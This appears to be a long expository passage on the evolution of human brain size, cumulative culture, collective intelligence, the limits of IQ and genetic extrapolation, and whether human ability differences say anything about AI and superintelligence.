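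Here α is the speed of adaptation. Across 128 species, leaf-eaters tended to have smaller brains, and species with complex mating systems tended to have larger ones. Leaf-eating, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variance in brain size that body size did not explain. Group size had a slightly negative effect, contrary to Dunbar's original finding.

Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* supports an ecological explanation for octopuses and their relatives, whereas *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the social explanation. Among primates, diet predicts brain size more consistently than social factors do. But a large brain may allow an animal to find fruit or live in a large group, so these correlations don't show what made brains grow. Human brains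 may also have grown for different reasons than those of other primates.

### Where the extra energy came from

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that human ancestors offset the energy needs of larger brains by evolving smaller guts. They calculated that a 65-kilogram person's brain is about 850 grams heavier than expected for a primate of that size, and the gut about 780 grams lighter. Both tissues use 11 to 12 watts per kilogram, so the extra brain tissue uses about 9.5 watts and the smaller gut saves about the same. Meat and cooked food, which are easier to digest, would have made the smaller gut possible.

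The trade-off between brain size and gut size doesn't appear in other mammals. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler examined 100 species, including 23 primates. After controlling for fat-free body mass, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts.

Humans also seem to have increased their total energy use. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured how much energy 141 people and a smaller number of zoo apes used in daily life. Allowing for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. If a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons, the extra neurons in a human brain use about 350 kilocalories a day, at the rate given in the previous section. The increase in total energy use could therefore supply all the extra neurons. A smaller gut may still have helped, but it is no longer needed to explain how humans could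 fuel a larger brain.

### Simulating a lifetime's energy budget

Another way to test explanations is to build a model in which brains evolve and see under what conditions they reach human size. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models a female who divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her acquire skills, which she uses to obtain energy for more tissue. She may use her skills alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

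González-Forero and Gardner built a model from measurements of the energy human tissue uses, then searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced human body and brain sizes. In the best mix, people faced nature alone in 60% of challenges and with a partner in 30%, and the other 10% were between groups. With this mix, the model predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average of 1.31 kilograms for women.

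Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals produced either large brains in undersized bodies or no large brains. If rivals' brains grow as fast as one's own, a larger brain brings in no extra food, and reproducing early is a better strategy.

In the model McElreath (2018) discusses in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, human-sized brains also evolved only if people kept gaining a lot from each new skill. Culture could have sustained those gains, because people learning from a whole community would not run out of useful things to learn, as they soon might alone. McElreath notes that this is speculation, because the model doesn't include culture, and that some results are sensitive to details such as how skill affects reproduction.

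The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers adjusted the mix of challenges and the shape of the learning curve to match just two numbers, adult brain and body size. The model also gives a long childhood and an adolescence at about the right ages, which is more impressive, although the researchers had chosen some other values by hand to fit human growth.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used the same model to follow evolution step by step, and concluded that the brain grew as a by-product of selection for fertility. In the model, fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries, and survival is constant. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. The brain changes only because mutations that affect it also affect follicles:

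change in brain size ∝ sum over all ages of (covariance of brain size with follicles at that age × selection on follicles at that age)

Mutations that enlarge the brain tend to be associated with more follicles later in life, so the brain evolves to be larger. If the two did not covary, brain size would stay the same.

In the model, a large brain is useful even though selection does not act on it directly. The skills it supports bring in energy that a female can later use for reproduction. The lack of direct selection follows from the model's assumptions about fertility and survival. If skilled people also lived longer, selection would act on the brain directly.

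*Why did the human brain size evolve* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model's predictions with fossils. The predicted path to *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well, but in the model Neanderthals reach their final brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. The model shows that hard ecological problems could have produced a human brain, but it doesn't show that they did.

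### The cultural brain

According to the cultural brain hypothesis, larger brains evolved to acquire, store and use knowledge, much of it from other people. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated populations in which a larger brain in itself lowers survival but can hold more knowledge that improves it. Brain size, group size and reliance on social learning then rose together. Groups grew partly because the same land can support more people when they know how to use it. This would explain Dunbar's correlation between brain size and group size without making social life the original cause.

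In some simulations, knowledge accumulated beyond what any individual could have discovered alone, and brains kept growing to hold it. This happened only under narrow conditions, such as very accurate copying and an environment where knowledge brought large benefits. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports similar feedback between brains and culture in another simulation.

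*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a 2017 study in which Sally Street and colleagues tested the idea with records covering 184 primate species. Species with more reports of social learning tended to have larger brains and longer lives. The accelerating brain growth in Püschel's fossils also fits the idea, although feedback between brains and social life could produce the same pattern.

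### Toddlers and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. But they did better than the apes on social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, getting about 74% right while the apes got about a third right.

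Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills for learning from others, not simply more general intelligence. However, the testers were human, which favoured the children, and the children had already spent two years learning from adults and picking up language. The study also didn't test adult humans, whose reasoning is far better than a toddler's. Still, it shows that children are well ahead of apes in social learning at an age when they aren't well ahead in physical reasoning.

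Adults depend on that learning to survive. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper's Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, the same fern the Yandruwandha ate, but prepared it differently, which probably left them short of vitamin B1. They were intelligent but had not learned the Yandruwandha's method, which people could use without knowing about vitamins.

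### Skills that build up in the laboratory

Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen imitated this process in 2008. They had people in chains of ten build paper planes or spaghetti towers, and each newcomer could watch earlier members at work. Later members built taller towers and planes that flew further, although they had no more practice than the first members.

People can improve a tool without understanding how it works. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person had five attempts and saw the last two attempts of the person before. Over chains of five people, the wheels became faster, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would win. A sophisticated tool is therefore poor evidence of how well its maker understands it.

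### Population size and the Tasmanian case

If copying is imperfect, a small population may lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this argument in 2004 with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than their model. With N learners, average skill changes each generation by

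−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the population, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 620 people if α is 7 times β, 1,700 if it is 8 times, and 4,600 if it is 9 times. Slightly harder skills therefore need much larger populations to maintain them.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Archaeologists had found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both thousands of years before Europeans arrived.

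Critics reply that Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population size. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected to the model itself, because people often learn from their parents rather than from the best expert in the population. If everyone copies a parent, a larger population doesn't give learners anyone better to copy.

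Evidence from outside Tasmania is divided on whether population size affects technology. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific island groups. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no effect of population size. Laboratory results also differ. Derex and colleagues found in 2013 that larger groups were better at preserving and improving a complicated design, while Caldwell and Millen found no advantage for larger groups making paper planes. Population size probably matters for skills that are hard to copy, if people can learn from many others. Tasmania is a weak example because nobody can tell whether people there forgot how to fish or chose not to.

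### Whether groups have a general intelligence

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have something like g. They gave 192 small groups varied tasks, such as brainstorming, solving matrix puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance. As with individual tests, this percentage adds little to the finding that the scores correlate. In the first study, five tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, so the first component had to account for at least (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the variance.

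The more surprising claim was that this collective factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence, with a correlation of 0.15 according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. The factor was higher in groups whose members took turns evenly and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. It also predicted results on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for a game of draughts against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design.

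*g versus c*, a meta-analysis of 1,359 groups, found that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to replicate the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues published their own analysis of 1,356 groups, which supported the factor and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2017, and *High-performing teams* quotes their estimate that members' average IQ accounts for about 80% of the differences between groups.

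An 80% share of the variance implies a correlation of about 0.9, which is too far from 0.15 for chance to explain. Differences in the tasks and in the correction for measurement error may account for the gap. Random grouping also makes average ability look less important. When researchers put strangers together in threes, the groups' average IQs have a standard deviation of only 15/√3, or 8.7 points, so differences in average ability explain less of the variation in performance.

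The evidence on reading emotions has problems too. The test that Woolley used is so easy for most people that it may not distinguish well between them, and scores on it correlate modestly with intelligence. Groups can waste their members' ability by letting one person do all the talking. But until independent teams reproduce the collective factor, members' individual ability is the better-supported predictor of how well a group will solve problems.

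## Reasoning from human differences to intelligence beyond the human range

Claims about intelligence beyond the human range often start from differences between people. Some writers extend the IQ scale upwards. Others add up the effects of the genetic variants that raise scores, or argue that the gap between an average person and a genius is tiny compared with the range of possible intelligence above genius. These inferences need checking, because nearly everything known about g comes from ranking people against one another.

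### Where the IQ scale ends

An IQ is a rank converted into a position on the normal curve. With eight billion people alive, the rarest possible rank is one in eight billion, which lies 6.33 standard deviations above the mean:

100 + 6.33 × 15 = 195

In practice the ceiling is lower, because IQ compares people of the same age. The top scorer among 130 million people born in the same year would get about 185. The formula still gives ranks for higher scores, but an IQ of 200 would mean one person in 76 billion, and no age group is that large. Most reported scores above 200 come from the old mental-age quotient. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant's 228, for example, came from a mental age of 22 years and 10 months at age ten.

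An AI system that solves every item on an IQ test ranks above everyone who missed one, but it can score no higher. A system that barely outperforms the best human would get the same IQ as one that solves in a second what would take that person a century. A claim that some future AI will have an IQ of 1,000 therefore has no defined meaning. It is more informative to report which problems a system solves, how long it takes and what it costs.

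### The best possible genome

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that the variants people already carry could combine to make someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, all by the same amount, and that the helpful version of each has a frequency of one half. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, so the average person carries 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000. The standard deviation is √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 70.7 copies. A genome with all 20,000 would be this many standard deviations above the mean:

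10,000 / 70.7 = 141

Hsu, a physicist, uses a rougher calculation and gets about 100 standard deviations. Someone six standard deviations above the mean would have only about 424 more helpful copies than average, so even the most gifted people have used very little of the available variation. The chance of getting all 20,000 helpful copies by luck is one in 10^6,020, so it isn't surprising that nobody has come close.

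The result depends heavily on how common the variants are. Hsu's data suggest that most of them are fairly rare and reduce ability. If the harmful version of each has a frequency of 10%, the average person carries 2,000 harmful copies, with a standard deviation of 42. A genome with none would then be 47 standard deviations above the mean instead of 141. These standard deviations measure only the genetic part of ability. With a heritability of 50%, 141 of them equal 100 standard deviations of IQ.

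Plant and animal breeders have produced changes on roughly this scale. Hsu cites an experiment in which breeders selected maize for oil content over more than 100 generations, until the high and low strains differed by 32 of the original standard deviations. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

Adding up genetic effects works well for people who exist. Relatives' IQs are alike roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as expected if effects add. But nearly everyone alive is within six standard deviations of the average, and over such a short range almost any curve looks straight. Suppose a genome with x standard deviations more helpful copies than average gives an ability x − 0.05x² standard deviations above the mean. The squared term would account for only 0.5% of the genetic variance, so researchers could easily miss it. Yet ability would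 never exceed five standard deviations above the mean, and a genome with 20 standard deviations of extra helpful copies would produce an average person.

Height shows that extrapolating in a straight line can give impossible results. With as many variants and a heritability of 80%, the same calculation gives a man about nine metres tall. His bones would fail, because weight rises with the cube of height and bone strength only with the square. Breeders avoid such failures by changing their animals a little in each generation and using only those that survive and reproduce. Their results make it likely that some possible human genomes are better than any so far, but the figure of 141 is not an estimate of how much better.

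### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose among embryos by polygenic score, which offers much smaller gains. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, compared the embryo with the highest score to the average embryo from the same couple. Siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the population, so the expected gain in IQ points is

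gain = k × 15 × r × √½

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and k is how far the best of several random draws from a normal curve lies above the mean on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, so r was 0.21:

- Five embryos: 1.16 × 15 × 0.21 × 0.71 = 2.6 points
- Ten embryos: 1.54 × 15 × 0.21 × 0.71 = 3.4 points

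Their simulations gave about 2.5 and 3. Newer scores predict IQ better, but studies have produced different estimates of how well they do so within families (see the section on DNA). The table applies the formula to those estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | r within families | Five embryos | Ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| British twins aged 25 | 0.15 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 0.21 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
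| UK Biobank siblings | 0.36 | 4.4 points | 5.9 points |
| The same siblings, corrected for test error | 0.46 | 5.7 points | 7.5 points |
| A perfect score, with a heritability of 50% | 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom earlier assumed a perfect polygenic score and reached the 11.5 points in the bottom row. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos with the best possible score based on common variants would add about 6 points. It compares this with an average change of 8 points when the same person retakes a test after a month. On a test as reliable as the WAIS-5, the average change is closer to 4.5 points, and a genetic advantage would last, unlike the effect of a bad day.

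Choosing from a thousand embryos would only about double the gain from choosing among ten, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues tested this for height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average. They also warn that selecting for IQ could raise the risk of autism and anorexia, which share some genetic variants with IQ, and that breeding dairy cattle and broiler chickens for production has caused serious health problems.

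Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had worked. They thought it could have far larger effects if combined with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. A laboratory could select an embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with cells from another selected embryo and repeat, without waiting for each generation to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations. But each round would make the embryos genetically less like the people whose DNA researchers used to build the score, so its predictions would become less reliable as the gains grew. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues thought the stem-cell technique was not close to human use.

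### How wide the human range is

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people picture intelligence as a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought the two would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, with much room above them. If so, an AI system that reached the bottom of the human range might soon pass the top.

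People's brains have the same parts and mostly differ in volume by 10% or 20%, while the average human brain is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Hsu notes that a person and a chimpanzee differ at about ten times as many positions in their DNA as two people do. He thinks people differ mainly in how the same biological components combine.

Similar brains can still produce very different results. A few scientists produce far more than most, and most people could not prove an important new theorem however long they tried. So the human range may be narrow if we compare brains but wide if we compare achievements.

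In games such as chess, people and machines can be rated on the same scale. Weak club players have a chess rating of about 1,000, the world champion about 2,850 and the best programs about 3,600. The range from weak club players to the champion is more than twice as wide as the gap between the champion and the best programs. Machines took 30 years to cross that range. Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in tournaments at the level of a weak club player in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

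Other crossings were much faster. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, needed only three days of training to go from random moves to beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But researchers had spent decades learning how to build such a program, so the speed of the crossing depends on whether one counts training time or research time. In mathematics, the crossing was fast even in research time. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out the same month.

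Critics of Yudkowsky's picture object that no single scale covers mice, people and machines. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, so its position depends on how much arithmetic counts. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure that averages a system's success over all environments that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected success

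K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate K in general, and its value depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can make almost any system look intelligent or stupid. The objection is therefore a good reason not to place Einstein and a mouse at exact points on a line. But we can still compare performance on particular tasks, and the width of the human range varies from task to task.

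### Whether AI systems have a general factor

AI developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treated language models as human test-takers and benchmarks as subtests. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

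Much of that reflects progress over time, since newer models do better at almost everything. It is like testing children of four and sixteen together without adjusting for age. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell to 77% and the average correlation was 0.71. As with human tests, that correlation alone guarantees most or all of the figure:

(1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 77%

A larger study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66% in 591 models. So AI systems show a positive manifold, at least on the benchmarks that developers tend to report.

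Krakauer argues that this general factor has weakened as companies have built more specialised models. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Groups of seven are too small to establish a trend, and a statistical test did not confirm a second factor. After the general component was removed, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But when five benchmarks load about equally on a component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, with or without a trade-off.

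Even a strong general factor would be little evidence of how capable the models are. If every model improved by the same amount, the correlations would stay the same. The correlations may also have different causes than they do in people, because many models learn from similar data and companies train them with the benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measure.

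### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could surpass people. A speed superintelligence would do what a human mind does, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Its signals would travel faster than those in axons, and it might also exceed the limit of about 10 bits per second on human behaviour. Differences between people provide little evidence about this form, because even the quickest people have nerve fibres much like everyone else's.

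A collective superintelligence would consist of many minds working together, so it would avoid the limits that the pelvis, the food supply and long neural connections place on a single brain. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The Limits of Intelligence* remarks that even if nobody could ever be smarter than von Neumann, a few million of him would change civilisation. Computers can copy a trained system exactly, while every human expert has to spend years learning. But exact copies tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging a thousand copies' answers only cuts the variance of the error by about half, and averaging a million does hardly any better.

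Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, would think at least as fast as a person and much better, as people think better than chimpanzees. Such a machine could have more units and connections than a skull can hold, and might follow many lines of thought at once. The physical limits on neurons don't rule one out. IQ research is least informative about this form because people share one basic brain design, so their scores can't show what a different design would add.

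### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued against such ideas in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that a brain solves problems only together with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and a person who grew up without language or teachers would not invent modern science. In his view, most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions, so other factors would still limit what an improved brain could do. He added that most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary.

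That last point is weak, because an imperfect correlation is consistent with many high scorers having ordinary careers, and achievement keeps rising with ability within the top 1%. The argument from culture is much stronger, and the history of cumulative culture supports it. Krakauer makes a related point about machines, comparing a benchmark that forbids tools to an intelligence test that forbids a literate person to write anything down. But dependence on culture doesn't limit AI systems to the human level, because language models learn from a large part of what people have written and can use calculators, search engines and other programs.

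The environment matters much less in some fields than in others. Proving VP ≠ VNP requires earlier mathematics and a great deal of reasoning, but no laboratory. Theoretical physics is similar, and *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own. But whoever sets such a problem has already decided what to work out, which is often the hardest part of research.

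Testing a better idea in medicine still requires waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. If a project is 75% thinking and 25% waiting for experiments, a mind that thought infinitely fast would still need a quarter of the original time to finish it. Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments by choosing more informative ones, but not to zero if the project depends on facts that nobody has yet discovered.
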